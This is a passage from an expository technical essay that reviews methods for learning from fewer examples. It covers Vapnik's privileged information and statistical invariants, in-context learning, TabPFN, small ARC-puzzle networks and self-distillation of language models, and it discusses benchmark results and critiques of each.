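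Provodin and colleagues examined two newer methods for neural networks. One is a form of distillation, in which a first network learns from both x and x*, and a second network, which sees only x, learns to imitate its answers. Vapnik was among the researchers who proposed this use of it. Their tests included an artificial problem with 50 inputs, where x* was the exact distance of each example from the true boundary, while the labels contained random errors. Provodin and colleagues repeated the test with more examples:

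| Training examples | Accuracy without privileged information | Accuracy with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

Provodin and colleagues emphasise that the advantage disappears as the data grow. But in the same figures, 200 examples with explanations worked about as well as 2,000 without them, which is the kind of reduction Vapnik had in mind. The test's weakness is that its teacher, like the oracle, gives away the answer. The distance is a linear function of the 50 inputs, so 50 examples are enough to calculate the boundary exactly.

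A more realistic test used MNIST digits. The first network received the full images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the second received versions reduced to 7 × 7. With 300 or 500 training images, distillation had seemed to improve accuracy considerably, but the original researchers had stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained all the networks for longer, the advantage soon disappeared. Distillation therefore didn't reduce the number of examples needed in this test. It didn't save computation either, because the first network needs its own 50 passes before the second can start.

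The other method, TRAM, trains a network with two output sections that share their earlier layers. Only one section receives the privileged information, and only the other is used after training. In the original demonstration, 30% of the labels were random, and x* indicated which ones. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network. Provodin and colleagues replaced x* with zeros and got the same result, so the improvement came from the network's design. After enough training, an ordinary network did just as well.

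They also tested both methods on four real datasets. In the table, "full access" means a network that can use the privileged information on new cases too. The first two rows show a score on which guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 100. The other rows show accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary network | Distillation | TRAM | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
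| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The network with full access to the privileged information did better in every case, so the information was useful, but neither method passed on the benefit. Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence that learning with privileged information works in realistic settings.

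This conclusion goes somewhat too far when applied to learning from few examples. The heart disease data cover about 260,000 people and the smoking data about 900,000, and with that much data even an ideal teacher would add little. The privileged information also consisted of ordinary table columns, such as age and income, which nobody had chosen as explanations. Some of it may have been impossible to predict from the other columns. Provodin and colleagues also did not test SVM+ or the 2015 knowledge transfer method. Their results with longer training and with zeros are more damaging, because they show that researchers had credited explanations with improvements that had other causes. The protein results are harder to explain away because some of the reductions were so large, but they too would be more convincing if somebody repeated the experiments with random features in place of the shapes.

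Explanations can also take extra work. Surgical records and later exchange rates are available without it, but Pavlovitch had to describe every training digit individually, which surely takes longer than labelling a few more. Writing explanations for individual examples makes sense mainly when examples are hard to get, as with a rare disease. Human teachers rarely work this way. They are more likely to make one statement that applies to every case, such as that an 8 is roughly symmetrical, and Vapnik's later work on predicates tries to use such statements.

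## What are Vapnik's predicates, and do they reduce the data needed?

According to an English proverb, anything that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. Vapnik uses it to explain how a teacher can help with general statements instead of comments on single examples. The learner first discards every rule that disagrees with what it knows about how ducks look, swim and quack, then picks the best of the remaining rules. Vapnik calls these steps the first and second selection problems. The classical theory deals only with the second, because it takes the remaining rules, called the admissible set of functions, as given.

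Vapnik and Izmailov (2019), in *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, turned the idea into a method called learning using statistical invariants, or LUSI. A predicate here is a function ψ(x) that measures some property of an example, such as how symmetrical an image is. In logic a predicate is either true or false, but Vapnik's predicates can take any value. The labels are now 1 for members of a class and 0 for everything else, and the learner looks for a function f(x) that gives the probability that x is a member. It considers only functions that satisfy

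(1/ℓ) Σ ψ(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) = (1/ℓ) Σ ψ(xᵢ) yᵢ

This equation is a statistical invariant. The right-hand side is an average over the ℓ training examples, and the left-hand side is the same average with the rule's estimates in place of the true labels. The same predicate can be used for many problems, but the invariant depends on the data.

### An example with ten images

Suppose a learner has to tell 8s from 0s and has five images of each. The teacher says that the centre of the image matters, since the strokes of an 8 cross there. The predicate is the darkness of the centre, from 0 for white to 1 for black. The last two columns show the probability of an 8 under two candidate rules.

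| Image | Darkness of centre | Label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying each image's darkness by its label, adding the results and dividing by ten gives 0.35. Rule A, which gives every image an even chance of being an 8, produces 0.20, so the learner rejects it. Rule B gets three images wrong but still produces exactly 0.35, because the 8 it misses has a darkness of 0.3 and the two 0s it mistakes for 8s have darknesses that add up to 0.3.

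A second predicate can eliminate rule B. The simplest one is ψ(x) = 1, which requires the expected number of 8s to equal the number in the training data. Rule B fails this test because it predicts six 8s and the data contain five. Rule A would pass, since it gives each of the ten examples a probability of one half, which also adds up to five.

Any function can serve as a predicate. A good one eliminates many rules, but many are useless. In his 2020 lecture, Vapnik gave "play chess like a duck" as an example of a useless predicate. No animal in the training data plays chess, so ψ is zero for all of them, the invariant becomes 0 = 0, and every rule satisfies it.

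### Two ways to approach the right function

Vapnik derives the method from a distinction in mathematics between two kinds of convergence. Let f₀ be the true probability function and f_ℓ the learner's estimate from ℓ examples. Strong convergence means that the estimate approaches the function itself as ℓ grows:

∫ (f_ℓ(x) − f₀(x))² dμ(x) → 0

Weak convergence means that averages of the estimate approach the right values:

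∫ f_ℓ(x) φ(x) dμ(x) → ∫ f₀(x) φ(x) dμ(x), for every function φ

Here μ is the weight given to each x, and φ ranges over all functions whose squares have a finite integral. Strong convergence implies weak convergence, because a small difference between two functions makes only a small difference to their averages. The reverse can fail, as when the true probability is ½ everywhere and the estimate alternates between 0 and 1 in ever narrower bands. The estimate's average approaches the right value for every φ, but the estimate is still off by ½ at each point. If the learner considers only functions that are smooth enough, this cannot happen, and the two kinds of convergence coincide.

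Machine learning has relied on strong convergence, and Vapnik said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had overlooked weak convergence for 50 years. Weak convergence involves infinitely many averages, which nobody can check, so he proposes that a teacher choose a few that matter. Vapnik and Izmailov call the theory that uses both kinds of convergence "complete" because the space of functions Vapnik works in has no third kind.

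Averages are also easier to learn than functions. Choosing among many rules requires uniform convergence, but estimating the average of one predicate, fixed in advance, requires only the ordinary law of large numbers. Under that law, the sample average approaches the true average as the sample grows. If the darkness of the centre typically varies by 0.2 from one 8 to the next, its average over 60 examples will usually be within about 0.03 of the true value. This is why Vapnik hopes that 60 examples per class are enough, although he said in the same interview that this still had to be proved with bounds.

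### Why a predicate is not a feature

A learner could also use the darkness of the centre as a feature, meaning one more input to the rule. Vapnik stresses that adding a feature raises the VC dimension, because the learner can then express more rules, whereas adding an invariant lowers it by removing rules.

For example, a linear function of eight measurements per patient has nine adjustable numbers, one weight for each measurement and a constant. An invariant is an equation these numbers must satisfy, so each independent invariant removes one degree of freedom, and nine of them leave only one function. If the nine predicates are the constant 1 and the eight measurements, that function is the one ordinary least squares would find. LUSI therefore adds something only for richer sets of functions, such as those defined by kernels.

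Invariants shrink the set, but they can also cause overfitting, because the learner measures their right-hand sides on the same few examples. When an audience member asked about overfitting, Vapnik answered that more predicates reduce it, and that infinitely many would leave only the desired function. This is true if the learner knows the true averages. But with averages from ten images, ten independent predicates force the rule to reproduce all ten labels exactly, including any that are wrong. That is extreme overfitting, so the predicates have to be few as well as good.

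### How the machine finds the rule

For functions defined by a kernel, the solution has a simple form:

f(x) = f_V(x) + Σ c_s g_s(x)

The function f_V is what the machine would learn from the data alone, and each predicate ψ_s adds a correction g_s. Suppose that for the darkness predicate, f_V gives a total of 3.0 over the ten images, while the labels give 3.5. If one unit of the correction adds 0.25, its weight c must be 2. With several predicates, each correction also changes the totals for the others, so the machine finds all the weights together by solving a set of linear equations, one per invariant. If f_V already satisfies the invariants, the corrections are zero.

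Vapnik and Izmailov also changed how the machine finds f_V. Least squares adds up the squared error of each example. Their version adds up products of errors for all pairs of examples:

Σᵢⱼ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) v(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The weights v(xᵢ, xⱼ) form the V-matrix, and with the usual choice they are larger for examples that lie close together. Errors in the same direction at neighbouring points therefore add to the total, while opposite errors partly cancel. This suits estimating probabilities. If half of a group of similar patients are sick, an estimate of ½ is off by ½ for each patient but right for the group as a whole.

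A softer version lets the machine violate an invariant but adds a penalty for doing so. It also works for neural networks, and changes only one step of their training. With the predicate ψ(x) = 1, if a network predicts too few 8s in a batch of images, training also pushes its output towards "8" on every image in the batch, in proportion to the shortfall.

### Results on medical and telescope data

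One of the 2019 experiments involved diagnosing diabetes from eight measurements, including body mass index and blood glucose. Vapnik and Izmailov reported that a support vector machine was wrong on 30.94% of new patients and their method on 22.73%. When they varied the number of examples, the error rate was lower with invariants and 71 examples (27.52%) than without invariants and 612 examples (30.43%). By these figures, invariants reduced the data needed by almost nine-tenths. On another data set, Sonar, the error rate fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

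The diabetes result depends on a weak baseline. In the slides for his lecture in January 2020, Vapnik gave the same results for LUSI, but the errors of the support vector machine at 562 and 612 examples were exactly five points lower, at 25.94% and 25.43%. He did not explain the change. The slides also have figures for MAGIC, a set of telescope recordings in which the learner has to tell gamma rays from other particles:

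| Data | Examples | Support vector machine | LUSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 71 | 28.42% | 27.52% |
| Diabetes | 151 | 26.97% | 24.56% |
| Diabetes | 304 | 26.35% | 23.78% |
| Diabetes | 612 | 25.43% | 22.60% |
| MAGIC | 242 | 20.51% | 17.35% |
| MAGIC | 491 | 20.93% | 15.91% |
| MAGIC | 955 | 18.89% | 15.19% |
| MAGIC | 1,903 | 18.03% | 14.25% |

With the lower baseline, training on 71 diabetes examples with invariants no longer gave better results than training on 612 without them, or even on 151. But 151 with invariants still did better than 612 without, so the method reduced the data needed by about three-quarters. On MAGIC, 242 examples with invariants did better than 1,903 without, a reduction of seven-eighths. The improvement on diabetes was smallest with 71 examples, at less than one point, which is disappointing for a method meant to help when data are scarce.

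It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the invariants, because LUSI also differs from the support vector machine in its V-matrix. Vapnik and Izmailov tested the two separately on artificial problems with a single input. With 48 examples, the error of the estimated function fell from 0.3756 for least squares to 0.1017 with both. Least squares still had an error of 0.1672 with 192 examples. For 48 examples, the lecture slides give 0.1432 for the V-matrix alone and 0.2166 for invariants alone, while the 2019 paper has these two figures the other way round. Vapnik said in the lecture that the V-matrix makes things "a little bit better", which fits the paper's figures.

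No teacher took part in these experiments either. For diabetes, the machine used nine general invariants, one for the number of sick patients and one for the average of each measurement among them. An expert on diabetes could presumably suggest better ones. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, automatically satisfies the same nine equations when fitted in the usual way without a penalty on its weights. It would therefore make a fairer comparison than a support vector machine, which does not estimate probabilities.

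### Handwritten digits

Vapnik and Izmailov extended LUSI to neural networks in 2020 and wrote that their methods need fewer examples than standard ones for the same performance. For the lecture, Vapnik had asked colleagues to add invariants to a deep network that learned MNIST digits from 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. His slides report three tests:

| Predicates | Error without | Error with |
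|---|---|---|
| The constant 1 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| One measure of light and dark bands | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Sixteen such measures | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The network without invariants had an error rate of 3.1% in one test and 3.4% in the others, although the stated settings were the same. That difference is larger than the improvement from either single predicate, so only the improvement from sixteen predicates, which removed about a sixth of the errors, looks like more than chance. The slides do not compare results for different numbers of images, so they do not directly show how much data the predicates save.

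Vapnik said at the end of the lecture that deep networks have an error rate of about 0.5% on MNIST after learning from 60,000 images. He challenged others to find predicates that would give the same result with 600 images, 60 of each digit, and to find a small set of basic predicates that would be enough. His own best result used 1,000 images and had more than five times the target error.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vapnik called using 60,000 examples "unacceptable" because, in his view, it suggested the field had gone in the wrong direction. He believed he already knew invariants that would meet the challenge, but he wanted universal ones that would also help with other images. A trick that works only for digits would reach 0.5% error without showing much about intelligence.

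### Thirty-one elements of a folk tale

Vapnik's hope that a few predicates will be enough comes partly from literary theory. In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), Vladimir Propp described Russian folk tales with 31 recurring elements, which he called functions. For example, somebody forbids the hero to do something, the hero does it anyway, and, in the last function, there is a wedding. Others later found the same elements in films, plays and television series. Vapnik concludes that a similarly small number of predicates probably describes all two-dimensional images. He compares predicates to Plato's world of ideas, where a few abstract ideas lie behind the many things we see.

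He also mentions music critics, who describe very different pieces with a limited vocabulary. For images, his only firm suggestion is symmetry. An 8 looks nearly the same when flipped left to right or top to bottom, a 3 only when flipped top to bottom, and an S matches itself after half a turn. He suspects that another predicate concerns an image's structure, such as whether it is heavier in one corner, but says he does not know how to define it.

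Propp's functions are a doubtful model for this, because a reader has to understand a story to apply them. Recognising that a character has forbidden something takes a lot of knowledge about people and language, which a program that receives only letters would have to learn. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, raised much the same point when he asked whether the units would mean anything without human brains to interpret them. Vapnik answered by returning to digits, where he thinks the necessary understanding is simpler. He considered language far too complicated, a problem "not for our century". Language models have since become very good at using language through what he calls the brute-force approach of adding more data, though he would distinguish using language from understanding it.

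### Who finds the predicates?

Vapnik regards the statistical part of the theory as finished and the choice of predicates as the remaining question. He calls this choice "the intellectual part of the learning problem", as quoted in *A Maximum Entropy Copula Model for Mixed Data*.

He has proposed one way to find them, which he compares to how physicists look for observations that contradict a theory. The machine first learns a rule, then searches for a region where the rule's estimates disagree with the data. For diabetes, this region was a range of body mass index and glucose values in which the expected number of sick patients differed from the actual number. Adding a predicate equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside forced the two numbers to agree, and the error fell from 22.73% to 22.07%.

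Such a search can easily find contradictions that are due to chance. Eight measurements form 28 pairs, each with a great many possible boxes, and in some of those boxes even a good rule will disagree with the data from a few hundred patients by chance. Correcting the rule there makes it worse. Uniform convergence was meant to deal with this problem of choosing after seeing the results, whereas the ordinary law of large numbers, which Vapnik appeals to, covers only predicates chosen beforehand. Vapnik himself called the method brute force on the Lex Fridman Podcast and doubted that a machine would find the smartest predicates.

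In the lecture, Vapnik argued that because any function can be a predicate, there must be one so informative that a learner needs hardly any data. Such a predicate does exist, but constructing it takes as much knowledge as giving the answer. The oracle in his work on privileged information had the same problem.

### What an average leaves out

The invariants are not new to statistics. *A Maximum Entropy Copula Model for Mixed Data* (2021) equates them with moment constraints, which require a model to reproduce certain averages of the data. It equates predicates with sufficient statistics, which carry all the information such a model uses, and notes that other statisticians had asked in 2012 how to search for informative predicates. Vapnik and Izmailov mainly add the combination with kernels and the V-matrix, and the idea that the averages should carry a teacher's knowledge.

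Liu, Fokoué and Krutz (2025), in *Learning Using Statistical Invariants*, argue that averages are badly suited to reducing the data a learner needs. Any rule that reproduces all the training labels also satisfies every invariant, because its predictions and the labels then give the same averages. If two rules both fit the ten digit images perfectly but disagree about new ones, no predicate can help the learner choose between them, however much the teacher knows about digits.

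This objection is strongest for neural networks, which can fit even random labels. Once a network has fitted its 1,000 digits, the invariants hold automatically, so any benefit has to come from their effect on training. The objection is weaker for the diabetes data, where similar patients have different labels and the machine uses only smooth functions. Even the best smooth function does not reproduce those labels, so invariants can change which function is selected. But overfitting with few examples usually means that too many rules fit perfectly, and invariants cannot distinguish between those rules because all of them satisfy the invariants.

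The averages lose much of what a teacher knows about symmetry. For example, a teacher may know that a 3 remains a 3 when it is tilted slightly. In his lecture, Vapnik showed how to turn this into predicates, using formulas for how an image changes when it is shifted, rotated or stretched a little. He measures a digit's symmetry by flipping it and checking how closely these small changes can bring it back to the original. But the invariant fixes only the average of this measure over the training images, so a rule can satisfy it and still change its answer when a particular 3 is tilted.

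Two common methods use the teacher's knowledge more fully. One, data augmentation, adds tilted copies of each training image with the same label. The other builds the symmetry into the network, so that its output responds correctly when any input is transformed. Convolution, for example, makes an image network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Vapnik calls it a single predicate and considers it the best idea deep learning has had. But unlike a LUSI invariant, convolution restricts the function at every input, so its success is evidence for built-in knowledge in general rather than for his method.

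Built-in symmetries can also mislead a learner. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that these symmetries improve sample efficiency on the assumption that the transformed examples are likely to occur in the test data. For example, a network that ignores half turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

### Tests by other researchers

Liu and colleagues write that LUSI has had very limited empirical success, and their own tests mostly support this. In one, they trained a neural network on 5,000 gamma rays and 1,000 other particles from the MAGIC data and tested it on equal numbers of each. The network was less accurate with the general invariants from the 2019 paper, one for the number of gamma rays and one for each of the ten measurements, than with no invariants. This is partly because the invariants tied the network to a training set with 83% gamma rays,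 while the test set had 50%. Still, real training data are often unbalanced like this, and invariants supplied by a teacher should not make a network less accurate.

The researchers' own predicate, which penalised mistakes on the rarer class, improved accuracy. But it used the labels, so it was not a predicate in Vapnik's sense, and simply giving examples from that class more weight worked about as well.

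They also tried to use a predicate to make the network rely on the part of a digit that matters most. An 8 and a 9 differ mostly in the lower half, so they used the summed darkness of the pixels there as the predicate, then mapped which pixels influenced the network's answers. The map showed no sign that the predicate had worked as intended. When they instead hid random parts of the upper half during training, the network did rely more on the lower half, although its accuracy hardly changed. The invariant specified what the lower half should average, but it did not require the network to base its answers on that half.

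In another test, the machine could use only two of the MAGIC measurements, and the other eight supplied the predicates. LUSI did no better than the same machine without predicates. Adding the eight measurements to the kernel helped considerably, but that amounts to using them as features.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning using granularity statistical invariants for classification*, had more success with a variant that works without a teacher. Their program sorts the training examples into clusters and builds one invariant for each cluster. They designed it partly to save computation, because they consider LUSI impractical for large data sets. They compared linear versions of five methods on 13 standard data sets. The variant was the most accurate on nine, tied on two and lost on two. Its largest lead over the best competitor was 1.6 percentage points, and on one data set it was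 2.7 points behind. It also has an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters.

The four competitors did not include LUSI itself. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues examined how many examples their method saves, and Liu and colleagues' training sets generally had at least a thousand examples. The figures for diabetes and MAGIC in Vapnik's slides are therefore still the most direct evidence that invariants reduce the data needed. They suggest a reduction by a factor of roughly four to eight in favourable cases, well short of the hundredfold reduction in his challenge.

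## How do today's models learn a new task from a few examples?

Large language models use none of Vapnik's methods, yet they can often pick up a task from two or three examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt shows a made-up operation, ◊, twice and then asks for a third result:

3 ◊ 5 = 16

2 ◊ 7 = 15

4 ◊ 6 =

The first line fits the rule "multiply the numbers and add 1", but it also fits "double their sum". The second line rules out doubling, which would give 18. A model that continues with 25 has learned the operation in context, meaning from the prompt alone, with no change to its parameters. It does this in three steps:

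1. It splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The list for the last "=" can thus take in the earlier pairs of numbers and their results.
3. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the last "=" to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

Anything the model has learned about ◊ is stored only in these lists, so anyone who uses ◊ in a new session has to provide the examples again.

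Two examples do not determine the answer. The rule "three times the first number, plus the second, plus 2" also gives 16 and 15, but it gives 20 for the third pair. A model that answers 25 must be using multiplication for some reason other than the examples, presumably because simple rules of that kind were more common in its pretraining text.

### Two accounts of what happens inside

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Pretraining gives the model a prior over possible tasks, and the examples in the prompt raise the probability of the tasks that fit them. If rules like "multiply and add 1" were 50 times as common in pretraining as the rival rule that gives 20, and both fit the examples equally well, the model should assign 25 a probability of 50/51 (98%). *Learning without training* (2025) sums this up as the model learning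 nothing new from the prompt and only conditioning on it. This fits the failures of the network that practised on invented languages, which got a very easy type of rule wrong because that type had never come up during its practice.

The other account is that the layers carry out something like gradient descent, the usual method of training, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Take a rule y = wx, and start from w = 0. For squared error, one step of size η gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

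η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The prediction is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by the inner product of its input with the new one. Attention can calculate such a sum without changing any parameter. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is right. It usually takes more than one step to get this close.

*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the evidence for this account. Most of it comes from training transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, on artificial regression problems. Akyürek and colleagues found that these networks' outputs closely matched those of gradient descent and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ahn and colleagues proved that a network trained as well as possible performs one step of a form of gradient descent, and that each further attention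 layer can add a step.

But ridge regression is also the Bayesian answer when the prior for the weights is a bell curve centred on zero, so the match supports both accounts. They may well be compatible, since Bayesian inference describes which answer the model reaches and gradient descent describes how it calculates that answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a hypothesis that combines them, in which small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones come closer because they can take more steps.

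It is less clear that this applies to a language model trained on ordinary text. *Learning without training* points out that earlier work mostly considered prompts made of input-output pairs, and describes prompts more broadly as acting like an implicit change to the model's weights. This description covers more kinds of prompt, but it is weaker evidence for gradient descent, because a change to the weights need not reduce an error.

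### TabPFN: a prior made from artificial tables

The Bayesian account is easier to assess when researchers choose the prior themselves. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, did this for tables, such as a hospital's list of patients with a column for each measurement and a column to predict. Their network, TabPFN, learned from about 100 million artificial tables, which a program generated as follows:

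1. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects.
2. Give each arrow in the diagram a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and add some noise.
3. Feed random numbers through the diagram to produce the rows, and choose some points in the diagram as columns and one as the label.

The researchers then hid the labels of some rows and trained the network to predict them from the others. Given a real table, TabPFN takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass. Its parameters stay the same, as in the ◊ example. Hollmann and colleagues note that its answers approximate Bayesian predictions, with the table generator as the prior.

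TabPFN was tested on 29 classification datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On each dataset, scores were scaled so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.752. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost's average to 0.822, still below the score TabPFN reached in 2.8 seconds.

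The saving in data was much smaller than the saving in time. With half the training rows, TabPFN did as well as the next best method with all of them. Training on 100 million tables gave only this twofold saving because the prior has to suit nearly any small table, so it can't contain much information about any particular one.

Pretraining TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, the same time as 84 four-hour tuning runs, though the hours are not strictly comparable because the rival methods ran on ordinary processors. TabPFN is also slower at making predictions. For a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

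The September 2026 version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs, its developer, reports that it ranks first on several public benchmarks. Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still do better on large tables and when the new cases come later than the training cases or from a different group, such as a new hospital. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these combinations. Above about 128,000 rows, doubling the number of rows quadruples its running time. The weights are free for research and testing but not for commercial use.

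To improve results on grouped data, the company changed its generator to produce more realistic grouped tables. So when the prior did not suit a kind of problem, people had to notice, change the prior and retrain the network.

### Small networks for ARC puzzles

A learner does not always need a vast amount of earlier data. The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 games, each show two to four pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, compare their own network, VARC, with other systems:

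| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, a language model | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| VARC | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Several VARC networks combined | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% |
| Average person | – | 60.2% | – |

The small networks learned only from ARC puzzles. Large models have since overtaken them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Mowshowitz's post on the model.

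The Hierarchical Reasoning Model uses two networks that update at different rates, a design its creators justified by analogy with the brain. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) cites an independent analysis which found that letting the model revise its answer over many rounds raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design added only about three points. Her Tiny Recursive Model therefore has a single network with two layers. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers, and revises them over up to 16 rounds. Each round repeats the same cycle three times, and each cycle updates the notes six times and then the draft once. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), her paper won first prize in that year's competition.

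A model with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. The version for Sudoku has only 5 million parameters and solved 87% of very hard puzzles after training on just 1,000. But it runs its network 336 times per answer (16 rounds of 21 updates), which takes roughly as much computation as one pass through a network with 1.7 billion parameters.

VARC depends heavily on extra training for each puzzle. The network receives only the new grid and a token that stands for the task, so it can learn the rule only by training on the puzzle's two to four example pairs. To get more training data, the researchers flip and rotate the grids and swap their colours. Training takes about 70 seconds per puzzle on one graphics card, or nearly eight hours for the 400 puzzles in the test.

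The network also needs its earlier training on 400 other puzzles, which the researchers expanded to about 400,000 pairs with a program that generates new examples of each rule. When it trained only on each new puzzle, it scored 26.4%. Shifting and enlarging the grids at random during training contributed 9.1 points to VARC's score of 54.5%, which allows two attempts. To answer, VARC solves 510 altered versions of the grid and takes a vote, which raised its first-attempt accuracy from 35.9% to 49.8%.

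These alterations are a form of data augmentation, so the gains come from knowledge people supplied, for example that shifting or enlarging a pattern doesn't change its meaning.

### From privileged information to models that teach themselves

Vapnik's idea of a teacher who sees more than the student has direct descendants in current practice. They go back to the distillation method that Provodin and colleagues tested, which David Lopez-Paz, Léon Bottou, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik proposed in 2016 under the name of generalised distillation. The student network, which never sees the privileged information, minimises

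(1 − λ) × (error on the true labels) + λ × (disagreement with the teacher)

The constant λ sets how much weight the teacher's predictions have in the student's training. These predictions are probabilities, which contain more information than labels. If the teacher gives one biopsy a 55% chance of being cancer and another 99%, the student learns that the first is a doubtful case.

In 2026 this became a popular way of training language models, with the same model as both teacher and student. *Search-E1* (2026) traces the approach back to the 2016 work, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) takes its definition of privileged information from Vapnik and Vashist. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the student receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution. The teacher, a copy of the model whose prompt also contains the correct solution, then reads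 the same text. At each token, the teacher gives probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so it adds little computation.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback, such as an error message from a program that crashed, as the privileged information. In one example, the model writes code to list the numbers from 1 to n, then gets feedback that n should not be included. Suppose the model originally assigned a probability of 0.9 to the token that includes n, and the copy given the feedback assigns it 0.1. That token's score is ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. Tokens on which the two agree score zero, so training changes the model mainly where it went wrong.

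The usual alternative is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit, and if all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. Hübotter and colleagues report that their method reached GRPO's final accuracy on programming problems with a quarter as many attempts, and finished at 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Zhao and colleagues got better results than GRPO in the same number of training steps, although they limited their method's attempts to 1,024 tokens and allowed GRPO's up to 16,000. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used a similar method for its Composer 2.5 model, adding short hints to the teacher's copy at points where the model could have behaved better.

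### Does the model learn from the hint?

Later tests cast doubt on whether Vapnik's theory explains these gains, even though the gains look like what he predicted. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found that Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same programming problems, holding back only some of the checks that each program had to pass. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested on new problems, GRPO raised three models' scores by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, while self-distillation lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9. On the training problems, self-distillation did lead early, but GRPO overtook it on two of the three models after about 160 steps.

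For the mathematics method, they changed what the teacher saw. The models they used can write out long reasoning before answering, a mode that the researchers switched off in the student. The table shows the accuracy of a student with 8 billion parameters on competition problems, which was 19.3% before training:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher with long reasoning on | Teacher with long reasoning off |
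|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Showing the correct solution worked no better than showing the wrong one, and with reasoning on, showing no solution worked best. The student improved because it learned to reason at length like the teacher, which the model already did in its other mode. Similarly, Provodin and colleagues found no loss in performance when they replaced privileged information with zeros.

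A teacher that knows the answer can skip steps that a student without the answer needs. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), teachers that saw only the problem raised accuracy on new problems by 16 to 23 points, while teachers that also saw the solution raised it by 6 to 11. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that an unrelated worked solution helped more than the correct final answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a student towards a better-informed teacher can leave the student with a worse strategy, even when the teacher scores higher.

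Privileged information seems to help when it contains something the model hasn't already learned. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the task was to learn new facts from articles. Student models answered 89% of questions correctly when the teacher model was given both the article and a worked answer, and 75% when it was given only the article. Adhinarta and colleagues tested only two methods on two families of models, and newer variants may do better. But there isn't yet good evidence that explanations let language models learn to reason from fewer attempts.

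### What one example costs

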